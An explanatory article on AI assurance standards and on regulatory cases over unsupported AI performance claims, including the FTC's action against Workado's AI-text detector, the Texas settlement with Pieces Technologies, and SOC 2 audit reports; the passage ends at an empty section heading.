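# AI assurance and marketing claims: the evidence, controls and accountability that assurance requires

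## What assurance is and how it differs from a sales claim

In AI assurance, someone outside the sales department checks a claim about an AI system against stated criteria, using evidence, and is accountable for the conclusion. Those who need this check are mostly outsiders, such as a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, the hospital's insurer, a regulator or a patient. They cannot inspect the system themselves, so without assurance they have only the seller's word. Accountants and product certifiers have worked on the same problem for decades with company reports and manufactured goods, and AI assurance borrows most of its vocabulary from them.

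Sellers often make claims like "our system is safe and unbiased", which nobody can check because nobody can say what would make them false. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) gives a similar example. An auditor cannot check "the system is fair", but can check whether a system selects people from different demographic groups at rates within a defined tolerance. Brown writes for BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, and so has a stake in the subject, though this point hardly depends on that interest.

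Suppose the product is a model that sorts household insurance claims, paying some at once and sending the others to a human for review. To make "unbiased" checkable, the vendor would have to supply at least this much:

| Element | What the vendor would have to state |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 3.1 of the model, with the settings the insurer actually runs |
| Use | Sorting household claims in Ireland into immediate payment or human review |
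| Criteria | The share of valid claims that go to review, compared between customers under 30 and customers over 60 |
| Threshold | A difference of no more than three percentage points |
| Evidence | The system's log of every decision in the period, matched with customers' dates of birth |
| Date | Decisions from 1 January to 30 June 2026, in a report dated 15 September 2026 |
| Assessor | A named firm, and a named person in it, with no stake in the product |

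The new claim is much narrower than the slogan. It covers one country, two age groups and six months, and it leaves out ethnicity and disability. "Safe" would need a separate claim, starting with a list of the harms in question. Unlike the slogan, the new claim can turn out to be wrong. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, an assessment can demonstrate that a product does not meet the requirements.

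### The parts of an assurance engagement

ISAE 3000 is the general standard for this work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote it for accountants who examine something other than past financial figures, such as a sustainability report or a company's statement that it has obeyed a law. National bodies publish their own editions, such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). An "engagement" is the job the assessor takes on.

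Assurance involves at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, which for an AI system is usually the company that develops or runs it. The assessor, whom accountants call the "practitioner", gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users are the people the assessor expects to rely on that conclusion. Someone must also commission the work and someone must do the measuring, and these roles may fall to the same parties or to others. In the insurance example, the vendor might pay a laboratory to compute the review rates, while the insurer hires an assessor to check the laboratory's result.

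Accountants distinguish the subject matter from the information about it. The subject matter is the thing measured, in this case the model's decisions. The information is the result of measuring those decisions against the criteria, for instance "the two rates differ by 2.1 points". The assessor must then judge whether that information contains a material misstatement, meaning an error or omission big enough to matter to the people who rely on it.

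An assurance conclusion depends on the criteria used to reach it. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable, meaning that different assessors would get reasonably consistent results from them. Users must also be able to see them. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The choice of criterion can largely determine the result. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by repeat purchases within three months. Criteria from a law or a recognised expert body are normally presumed suitable, but if criteria were written for a single engagement, the assessor has to work out whether they would mislead. According to Brown, most criteria in AI auditing are still written for single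 engagements.

The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more of it does not necessarily make up for poor quality. The assessor must weigh evidence against the claim as well as evidence for it. Judging how much is enough is harder for an AI model than for a ledger, because a model's outputs vary with the input and sometimes from one run to the next. Brown lists the question of sufficiency among those the profession has yet to settle.

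Suppose the assessor cannot get the whole log and samples 1,000 valid claims from each age group, of which about 30% went to review. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about two percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus four points. Even a measured difference of zero would not show that the true difference is under three points. Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 16,000 claims from each group.

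The assessor must give the conclusion in a written report that names the criteria, the responsible party and the level of assurance, summarises the work, sets out any significant limits of the measurement, and is dated and signed. If the assessor finds nothing materially wrong, the conclusion is "unmodified". A qualified conclusion accepts the claim "except for" some matter, an adverse one rejects it, and in a disclaimer the assessor declines to conclude because there was not enough evidence. An assessor may issue a badge or symbol only with a written report that readers can easily find. A conclusion about a process covers only the period of the engagement. If the insurance vendor ships release 3.2 in July, for example, a report on release 3.1 between January and June does not cover it.

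Unless the law compels it, an assessor should not accept a job as an assurance engagement if they find beforehand that the criteria are unsuitable, expect not to get the evidence, or are so restricted by the client that they could not reach a conclusion. The assessor must also be independent. The accountants' code of ethics lists the usual threats to independence: self-interest, self-review (checking one's own earlier work), advocacy, familiarity and intimidation.

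Whoever makes a measurement and the assessor who checks it are separately accountable. The measurer must have a reasonable basis for the measurement and cannot treat the assessor's later visit as a substitute. One partner on the assessor's team takes responsibility for the engagement and the report, and hiring a machine-learning expert does not reduce that responsibility. The assessor must keep a file from which an experienced outsider could reconstruct what the team did, what it found and how it reached its conclusions.

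A scheme built for accountants may not suit AI. The usual objection is that AI systems change and behave in ways balance sheets do not. Brown responds by citing the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, including of their recommendation and moderation algorithms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. Brown reports that the structure held up well and that the auditors could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk-management process. But they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because hardly any criteria existed and each firm had to construct its own from the text of the law. Brown has reason to favour the standard, since BABL AI had lobbied the Commission to choose it. Still, the weakness Brown admits is serious, because without agreed criteria for "fair",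 even an assessor with an excellent method is little better able to judge whether a system is fair than someone who has only read the slogan.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assessors can provide reasonable or limited assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, they do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. They state their conclusion positively, saying that in their opinion the claim is fairly stated in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, they do less work and accept a higher risk. They state their conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the claim is wrong.

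Reasonable assurance takes considerably more work than limited assurance. For limited assurance on the insurance claim, an assessor might ask the vendor's staff how they compute the review rates, compare quarterly totals and look for anything odd. Reasonable assurance requires the assessor to understand the controls over the figures and to check that they are in place by doing more than asking the people in charge of them. If the assessor intends to rely on a control, such as a restriction on who can edit the decision log, the assessor must also test whether it works. Even in limited assurance, an assessor who finds a sign of material error must investigate until it is clear whether there is one.

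Limited assurance covers a wide range, from confidence that is only just "clearly more than inconsequential" to nearly the level of reasonable assurance. The report must therefore describe the procedures in some detail and warn that the assurance obtained is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. A buyer needs that description, as well as the conclusion, to judge how much confidence the conclusion supports.

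Two rules restrict when an assessor can fall back on limited assurance, the weaker form. Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance. An assessor who set out to give reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance just because they could not find the evidence. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, since assessors test selectively, controls can fail and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The AI Assurance Levels that researchers have proposed for reviews of frontier AI developers are a separate scale.

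### Evaluation, audit, attestation, certification and accreditation

People in AI policy use terms such as "evaluation", "audit" and "verification" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, groups all three, when done by outsiders, under "third-party AI assessment". The differences matter to a buyer because each activity produces a different kind of statement.

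An evaluation is a test of how a model or system behaves, such as a benchmark score or an attempt to provoke harmful answers. It can provide the most direct evidence of that behaviour. On its own, it doesn't establish whether the result is good enough for the intended use, whether the tested version is the one on sale, or who is accountable if the result is wrong. Brown describes assurance as a layer above testing, in which an independent professional judges the test results and gives an opinion that others can use.

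ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets specified requirements. The auditor has to know the requirements before starting. An audit may cover a product, a process or a whole management system, and a company may audit itself, so an audit is not necessarily thorough or independent.

"Attestation" has two meanings. For accountants, it is an engagement in which a practitioner gives an opinion on what someone else has measured. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. Certifiers use the word much more broadly. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure initiative, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition: the issue of a statement, based on a decision, that somebody has demonstrated fulfilment of the requirements. Under that definition, a company's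 declaration about its own product is also an attestation, so a reader who sees the word in a brochure should check who signed the statement. The same page adds that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

Two other services can be mistaken for assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out steps the client has chosen and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. In a consulting engagement, the adviser recommends improvements for the client's own benefit. Both can be useful to a vendor, but neither gives an outsider an opinion on the vendor's claim.

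Certification is a third party's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. It makes holders comparable, since two holders of the same certificate have met the same requirements, and a purchasing department can ask for it by name. However, it covers only what the standard covers. Brown observes that a company certified for the way it manages AI may still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results. Accreditation applies to the certifier and does not assess any particular AI system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as an assessment of whether an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. UKAS, the British accreditation service, is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems.

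Evaluations and audits can be done by the responsible party or by outsiders, but only third parties can grant certification and accreditation. When a company vouches for its own product, certifiers call the result a declaration. ISO/IEC call an activity first-party when the provider checks its own product, second-party when a customer or another body with a user's interest checks it, and third-party when the checker is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls for an internal audit is still doing first-party work. Independence is freedom from another's control, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. A firm that hopes for the same client's business next year may be independent but not fully impartial.

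Internal assessors know the system, can see the code and incident reports, and can object before a launch. However, they cannot give outsiders much reason to believe them, because their employer profits from a favourable assessment. Third-party assessors can, but only if they have enough access to the system, which they often lack. The UK government reports that assurance firms name poor access to information as a barrier. Their clients worry about trade secrets and security, put commercial delivery first, or do not realise what risks their systems carry. An outside assessor without enough information may know less than the internal team but sound more authoritative. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

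### Ranking evidence by its dependence on the responsible party

The accountants' standard contains a few rules of thumb about evidence. Evidence from outside the responsible party is generally more reliable than evidence from inside. Internal records are more reliable when the controls over them work. An assessor's direct observation is better than somebody else's report, and a document from the time of an event is better than a later recollection. All of these rules have exceptions, since an outside source, for example, may be ignorant or biased. For AI systems, these rules suggest the following order, starting with the evidence that leaves the assessor most dependent on the responsible party.

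1. Statements. The assessor interviews staff or obtains a signed letter from management. Everything rests on the speakers' honesty, memory and knowledge. An assessor under ISAE 3000 must ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over all relevant information, but such a letter never suffices by itself.
2. Documents. Policies, design papers, minutes and the company's own test reports fix a story in writing and give the assessor something to compare with the interviews. A policy proves that somebody wrote a policy. Whether anyone followed it is another matter, and a company can write documents for the assessor's benefit.
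3. Logs. The system makes these records as it runs, so they show what happened rather than what somebody intended. The responsible party still decides what to log, stores the files and may choose the extract. An assessor who pulls the extract personally, and checks who could have altered the files, depends on the company a good deal less.
4. Tests the assessor repeats. The assessor reruns the company's own test with the company's data and code. This exposes invented figures, faulty arithmetic and results that nobody can reproduce. It does not expose a test that was too easy, because the assessor inherits the questions, the measure and the threshold.
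5. Tests the assessor designs. Here the assessor chooses the inputs, the measure and the number of trials, and can look where the company did not. Some dependence remains even so. The company supplies the system, and the assessor has to establish that it is the version customers use, with the same settings.

Evidence that ranks high in this order can still be irrelevant to the question being assessed. Tests cannot show whether a manager approved the release or whether anyone will notice if the model later deteriorates. To answer those questions, the assessor needs minutes, assigned duties and alert records. Assessors can also learn more by comparing different kinds of evidence. For example, if interviews describe weekly monitoring but the logs contain no alerts for five months, the assessor can see a possible discrepancy that neither source would reveal alone.

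### A framework for AI and its first trials

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, is a recent attempt to turn these ideas into a working procedure for AI. The accounting firm PwC and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology funded the framework, which first circulated in January 2026.

They distinguish assurance from audit in three ways. An audit, in their usage, examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, to find fault. Assurance examines both the outcomes and the process behind them, continues through the system's life and aims at improvement. They treat the audit as one large component of assurance. The distinction is useful but somewhat idiosyncratic. They take the accounting side of it from an accounting firm's blog, whereas the accountants' standard-setters treat an audit as a kind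 of assurance engagement, and ISO/IEC's audits may examine processes. Aiming at improvement also creates what the accountants' code calls a self-review threat, because an assessor who recommends a fix and grades it a year later is partly reviewing his or her own advice.

The assessor first identifies named individuals for six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities the system affects. A responsibility matrix sets these roles against the stages of the system's life, from the "value proposition" (whether the organisation should use AI for the problem) through data, modelling and testing to deployment and monitoring. Each cell should record how far that role was involved at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the answers differ between systems. The assessor has to fill them in before scoring, because the top mark for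 consulting stakeholders depends on whether their involvement matched the matrix.

The assessor then interviews each person, asking what they were responsible for at each stage and which tools or processes helped them fulfil that responsibility. The assessor also asks general questions, such as who takes accountability when something goes wrong, and is supposed to collect the data, source code, models and documentation.

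The scoring uses a grid of 41 topics in five groups of stages. Every topic gets one score for process and another for outcome, from 1 (Lagging) through Basic and Intermediate to 4 (Industry-Leading), which makes 82 scores in all. On monitoring, a team that has not thought about the matter gets a 1 for process. A 4 for outcome requires working tools with alerts and regular interviews with users and affected people. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a rating for each stage:

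- rating 1 if the assessor lacked the access to score some topic;
- rating 2, below baseline expectations, if the lowest score is 1;
- rating 3, baseline but short of best practice, if the lowest score is 2;
- rating 4, in line with best practice, if every score is 3 or more.

The system takes the rating of its worst stage. A single Lagging score out of 82 therefore lowers the overall rating to 2, which makes it hard to hide a bad failing behind good averages. The rules are lenient at the top of the scale, because a system that scores Intermediate throughout receives the highest rating. Many of the cut-offs also depend on words like "some" and "most", such as whether some or most of the decisions at a stage were documented. Two assessors could easily disagree about these. Under ISAE 3000, criteria should give consistent results when different assessors apply them.

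The report template follows the format of an accountant's opinion. It identifies the system, the organisation and the date, lists the interviewees and the material the assessor reviewed, divides the responsibilities between the two sides, and gives an opinion on the whole system and on each stage. A table shows all the scores, and the recommendations after it take their wording from the next level up in the grid. The template has no line stating whether the assurance is reasonable or limited, so a reader would have to infer the strength of the opinion from the list of evidence.

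Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already decommissioned the tool. They interviewed four employees there. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still being tested. For that one they interviewed seven people, three of them end-users. They spoke to nobody from the affected communities. They also gave six experts in AI auditing and governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

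The interviews revealed real problems. The tagging tool was built largely because of pressure from the business to be seen doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, who responded badly to it in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, and knowledge had been lost along the way. The researchers conclude that an assessor should be involved early, while a bad idea is still easy to abandon and the people who proposed it are still available to explain it.

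The two trials are a weak test of the framework. They covered only two systems and eleven interviewees, and the researchers applied the method themselves. The researchers had also built the first version of the scoring grid partly from what they learned in the tagging case, then applied it to that same case. The larger problem is that they did not collect the data, the performance records or the documentation in either trial. They relied on statements alone, the lowest place in the ranking above, and left the half of the framework that deals with outcomes largely untested. Under a strict reading of their own rules, both systems would have received rating 1, for inadequate access. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, call the results exploratory and do not claim to have proved that the framework improves anything.

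The experts found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn, but one thought it too high-level and another thought it a poorer fit for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a large car manufacturer could not imagine any organisation from his or her career submitting to third-party assurance, because the internal governance team knows the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently lack the incentive. They suggest lowering the cost by concentrating on the earliest stage, and they call for research into whether regularly publishing assurance reports would put pressure on companies through their reputation and their customers.

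## An accuracy claim without evidence: the FTC's case against Workado

Companies that decline outside assurance must still obey advertising law. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against a company that advertises a performance figure without evidence for it. In 2025 it did so against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, which sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

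### Where the 98% came from

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised until June 2024 that its AI Content Detector could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy, or in some places 98.3%. It said the tool would catch text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Workado offered a limited free version and, from September 2023 to August 2024, an unlimited one for $49 a month. It promoted the tool mainly to marketers and other writers who wanted to know whether their copy sounded machine-made, but it also warned in its ads that AI-written text could affect how professors grade essays.

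Two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, built the model in Workado's tool for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-generated academic text, then released it for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, they report that it is 98.2% accurate on abstracts of the same kind. So Workado's figure was based on a real test, but of a different task. The students had also published a model trained on both abstracts and Wikipedia introductions, which would have been closer to what Workado was advertising.

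The developers who produced the evidence for Workado's claim had also tested the academic model on other kinds of writing and publicly posted results that counted against it. According to the FTC, the model was at best 74.5% accurate on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on marketing copy.

The 53% figure has been slightly distorted. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53% as the "accuracy rate" that independent testing had found on general-purpose content, and its head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is only the share of AI-written texts that the model correctly identified. The model's own developers did the testing, independently of Workado. The 53.2% figure is still the right one for a marketer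 checking ChatGPT drafts, because all of those texts are AI-written, but a teacher deciding whether to accuse a student needs to know how often the model wrongly flags human writing.

### What a flagged text means

A detector can go wrong in two ways, so it takes two numbers to describe it. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it lets through. The teacher wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that a flagged essay really is AI-written. That also depends on how common AI-written essays are. If their share is p, then:

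share of flagged texts that are AI-written = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose that a university runs 10,000 essays through the detector and that AI wrote 5% of them, or 500.

| Assumed performance | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 490 | 190 | 72% |
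| 53% sensitivity, 53% specificity | 265 | 4,465 | 6% |
| 53.2% sensitivity, 95.8% specificity | 266 | 399 | 40% |
| 99.7% sensitivity, 96.7% specificity | 499 | 313 | 61% |

Even if Workado's claim had been true in the most generous sense, more than a quarter of the students the tool flagged would have been innocent. If the tool were 53% accurate on both human and AI-written text, a teacher would learn almost nothing from a flag, which would raise the probability of AI authorship from 5% to about 6%.

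The second row probably understates the detector's performance. The complaint gives no specificity for non-academic text, but the two figures it does give allow a rough estimate. If half the texts in the 74.5% test were AI-written, and the 53.2% came from the same test, then specificity was 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or 95.8%. On those assumptions, the detector would miss nearly half the AI-written essays, and most of the essays it flagged would still be human work.

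The last row uses the students' results on research abstracts, the task they built the model for. In their test, which had equal numbers of human-written and AI-written abstracts, almost 97% of flagged abstracts were AI-written. If only 5% of the abstracts were AI-written and the error rates stayed the same, that share would drop to 61%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts tested. The detector in the third row would classify about 94% of the 10,000 essays correctly, mostly by passing the human-written ones. A program that never flagged anything would classify about 95% correctly. An advertised accuracy rate therefore means little unless the seller states what kinds of text were tested and in what proportions.

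### The duties in the order

The FTC voted 3-0 to approve the settlement. Its *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, covers any Workado product that detects or purports to detect AI-made content, including images. The order lasts 20 years.

Its main requirement is that Workado make no claim about how well such a product works unless the claim is not misleading and Workado already has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. This applies when Workado first makes the claim and every time it repeats it. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when considered with everything else known on the subject, so Workado could not quote the result on abstracts and ignore the 53.2%. The rule about repetition matters particularly for AI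 products because a company may replace the model without changing the advertisement.

The retention duty is unusually specific to machine learning. Workado must keep:

- the test protocols, with the reasons for choosing the methods and measures;
- the test data, with their sources and the proportions of each class;
- records of how it processed the test data, and how that differed from the processing of the training data;
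- records of what it did to keep training examples out of the test;
- its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses;
- the statistical analyses, including confusion matrices, which are tables of the detector's answers against the correct ones.

Workado would have struggled to explain in writing why research abstracts were a suitable test for marketing copy. A confusion matrix for non-academic text would have shown how many AI-written texts the detector missed. A separate record-keeping clause requires the company to keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including unfavourable tests and customer complaints, for five years after a claim last appears. An assessor would ask for this material early on, and companies have a strong incentive not to keep it.

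By 17 February 2026, 180 days after the order, Workado also had to email everyone who had subscribed to its detectors. In the email, which the FTC wrote, Workado tells customers that the FTC found no proof for the 98% claim and that Workado has stopped making it. The email contains no corrected figure or refund offer, and it ends with Workado's hope that customers will keep using the tool as a guide to improve their writing. Someone who subscribed in September 2023 could have waited more than two years for this email. The mailing list does not include people who used only the free version, or students and freelancers whose work a subscriber had checked.

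The fourth duty is to send the FTC a yearly compliance report, the first due in August 2026 and the last in 2029. Each report must describe in detail how Workado is obeying each part of the order. Someone must sign it under penalty of perjury with their full name and title, so at least one identifiable person is accountable for the contents. After 2029, the FTC has to request records from Workado, which then has ten days to produce them. Agency staff may also pose as customers.

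Workado paid nothing for the original claim, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). Each breach of the final order could cost the company up to $53,088.

### Why substantiation is weaker than assurance

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser holds for a claim when making it. In *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges*, the advertising lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) describe the long-standing American rule that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. They argue that AI has left this rule unchanged but made it harder to satisfy.

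The FTC alleged that Workado's 98% accuracy claim was false or misleading, or was unsubstantiated when Workado made it. On the second ground, the FTC does not have to prove how accurate the detector is. A company that advertises an accuracy figure without evidence is in breach even if a later test confirms the figure.

This puts the burden on the party best able to carry it, and it covers every objective claim without requiring anyone to commission an assessment. But the advertiser chooses the test, decides whether the result is good enough and keeps the evidence. No independent party draws a conclusion from that evidence, and customers see neither the evidence nor a report on it. In practice, an outsider sees it when a regulator demands it, and by then the claim has usually influenced customers. Workado's ads had been running since at least November 2022, and the final order came fourteen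 months after they stopped.

The FTC told the public in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) that Workado would have to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making any claim, but the final order contains no such requirement. The requirement was already missing from the April draft, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), which contained only a stray cross-reference to a "Public Statement" provision. The same cross-reference is in the final text.

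Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require Workado to submit its detector for third-party testing. The second group also wanted Workado to publish its tools' effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, replying that substantiation can include independent testing and that the existing duties fitted the conduct it had alleged. That answer is defensible for a case about one unsupported accuracy claim. Workado's customers must still rely on its word, although the company now faces a penalty if its claims are unfounded. There is also little settled practice on what evidence a seller should keep on file. Crowell & Moring observed in 2025 that the standards for competent and reliable evidence about AI performance were still developing.

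### A hallucination rate below one in 100,000

Even an honest company may be unable to gather enough evidence to support a claim of a very low error rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. A "hallucination" here is a statement in the summary that the patient's record does not support. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, a rate it guaranteed by contract. The guarantee determines who bears the cost of a failure, but it is not evidence of how often failures happen.

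The Texas attorney general later investigated a much stronger claim. Pieces had advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than 1 per 100,000, or one hundredth of 0.1%, according to *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

We can calculate the least evidence that could support such a figure. Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of finding no severe errors would be below 5%.

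To show that the rate of severe errors is below 0.1%, reviewers need to check about 3,000 summaries and find none. For a rate below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000. At five minutes a summary, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve people working full-time for a year. One severe error among the 300,000 would raise the requirement to about 474,000. If the reviewers overlook half the errors, the number of summaries they need to check with no severe errors found doubles to 600,000. A company can use software to check the summaries instead, but it then needs doctors to measure how many errors the software misses.

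For comparison, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 AI-written notes of primary-care consultations, in what they believed was the largest manual evaluation of its kind. Two reviewers read every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The researchers reported hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%, with 84 of these judged serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. This error rate cannot be applied to Pieces, because most of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, itself a vendor, and they were deliberately testing weaker and stronger set-ups. The size of the evaluation matters here because, if the doctors had found no errors in the 450 notes, they could have claimed an error rate below about 1 in 150 notes.

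Pieces had enough summaries to test its claim. It had generated more than 5.4 million by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It is unclear how many of them anyone had checked, by what method, and what counted as "severe". The attorney general's office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" but gave no measured rate in its announcement. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, maintained that it had reported its rate correctly and accused the office of misrepresenting the agreement. An outsider cannot tell from these statements who was right.

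Texas imposed no financial penalty. According to Fierce Healthcare, Pieces must disclose more clearly how it describes its tools' performance, and must tell customers and users how to use the products and what harm could result. The Texas Attorney General adds that hospital staff must learn how far they should rely on the summaries. These terms come closer than Workado's to what a user needs because they reach the people who read the output, but they still leave Pieces to describe its own tools' performance.

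### A 2026 case and the problem of borrowed figures

In May 2026 the FTC settled with Cox Media Group, a radio and television broadcaster, and two marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, over an advertising service called "Active Listening". The companies had told small businesses that an algorithm picked up relevant conversations near smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and relied on purchased email lists, as the local news site MyChesCo reported in *FTC Forces AI Ad Firms to Pay Over Deceptive Claims*. It also alleged that consumers had never agreed to being listened to. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports that, in the FTC's view, the companies would have broken the law even if the service had worked as advertised.

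The FTC made the settlements final in August and, unlike Workado's, they included payments. The Desk (2026), a media news site, reported that Cox would pay $880,000 and each partner $25,000 to help compensate Cox's customers. Anyone who traced the data going into the service could have seen, without any statistics, that it included no conversations, whereas Workado's customers had a working detector and would have had to test it to check its accuracy.

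The FTC pursued Cox's partners as well as Cox, and Workado had taken its figure from somebody else. A company that puts a vendor's AI into its own product and repeats the vendor's accuracy rate is making its own claim and needs its own basis for it. Lustigman and Greenbaum advise companies to verify a vendor's claims before repeating them, and to use contracts that require the vendor to provide technical documents, test reports and notice of material changes. Pointing to the vendor's website afterwards is unlikely to be enough. They also recommend recording each important claim's exact wording, where it appears, the product, the evidence, the limitations, the date of the last review and the person responsible.

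A publisher that wanted to advertise "98% accurate AI screening" of manuscripts would need to include the vendor's full test report as evidence in that record. The report should identify the model version, list the kinds of text tested and the number of each, and give sensitivity and specificity separately. The publisher would also need a reason to think that its manuscripts resemble the test texts, and the surest way to get one is to test the tool on its own manuscripts.

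Such a test can be very small if the claim is badly wrong. Given twenty marketing texts written by ChatGPT, a detector that catches 98% of AI-written texts would most likely miss none or one, while a detector that catches 53% would miss about nine. An afternoon's work would therefore have cast serious doubt on Workado's figure. Confirming a high figure takes longer. To support a specificity of at least 98%, the publisher would need to test about 150 human-written manuscripts without a false alarm, and more if there were any. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

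## Audit reports allegedly written before the evidence: the accusations against Delve

Workado's customers had only Workado's word for its accuracy, but companies that give their data to a software supplier usually want more. In the United States they ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls over the data. An AI start-up that wants large customers almost always needs one. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that had helped hundreds of companies get these reports, of writing the accountants' conclusions before anyone had looked at the evidence, which Delve denies.

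### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011 for businesses that handle other businesses' data, such as cloud providers and payroll processors. In Journal of Accountancy's April 2026 podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that SOC 2 is an attestation by a licensed accountant, with the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. This is reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels. SOC 2 is not a certification, although suppliers often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified". US state law reserves the work for licensed accountants. According to Deloitte's *Providing Assurance through SOC Reports*, they must follow independence rules similar to those for financial audits.

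The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Security is included by default, and the supplier chooses which of the others to add. A report on security alone gives a buyer no assurance that an AI product's answers are correct. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed updating the criteria.

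SOC 2 reports come in two types. Suppose a supplier promises to close the account of every departing employee within 24 hours. For a Type I report, the accountant checks whether the supplier's procedure, as it stood on one date, would achieve that. For a Type II report, the accountant also checks whether the procedure worked over a period, often between three months and a year. The accountant might sample the people who left and compare each one's last day with the date their account closed.

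A Type II report normally has five parts:

| Part | Author | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Accountant | The scope of the work and the opinion |
| Management's assertion | Supplier | A signed statement that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria |
| System description | Supplier | The product, the infrastructure, the people and the security measures |
| Controls and tests | Supplier for the list of controls, accountant for the rest | Each control, how the accountant tested it and the result |
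| Other information | Supplier | Optional remarks, such as why a control failed |

The supplier may hire a consultant or buy software to help with its part of the work, but the accountant has to design the tests, weigh the evidence and write the opinion. A software company that chose the controls, gathered the evidence and drafted the opinion would be assessing its own work, no matter who signed the opinion.

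### Software vendors and the accountants they recommend

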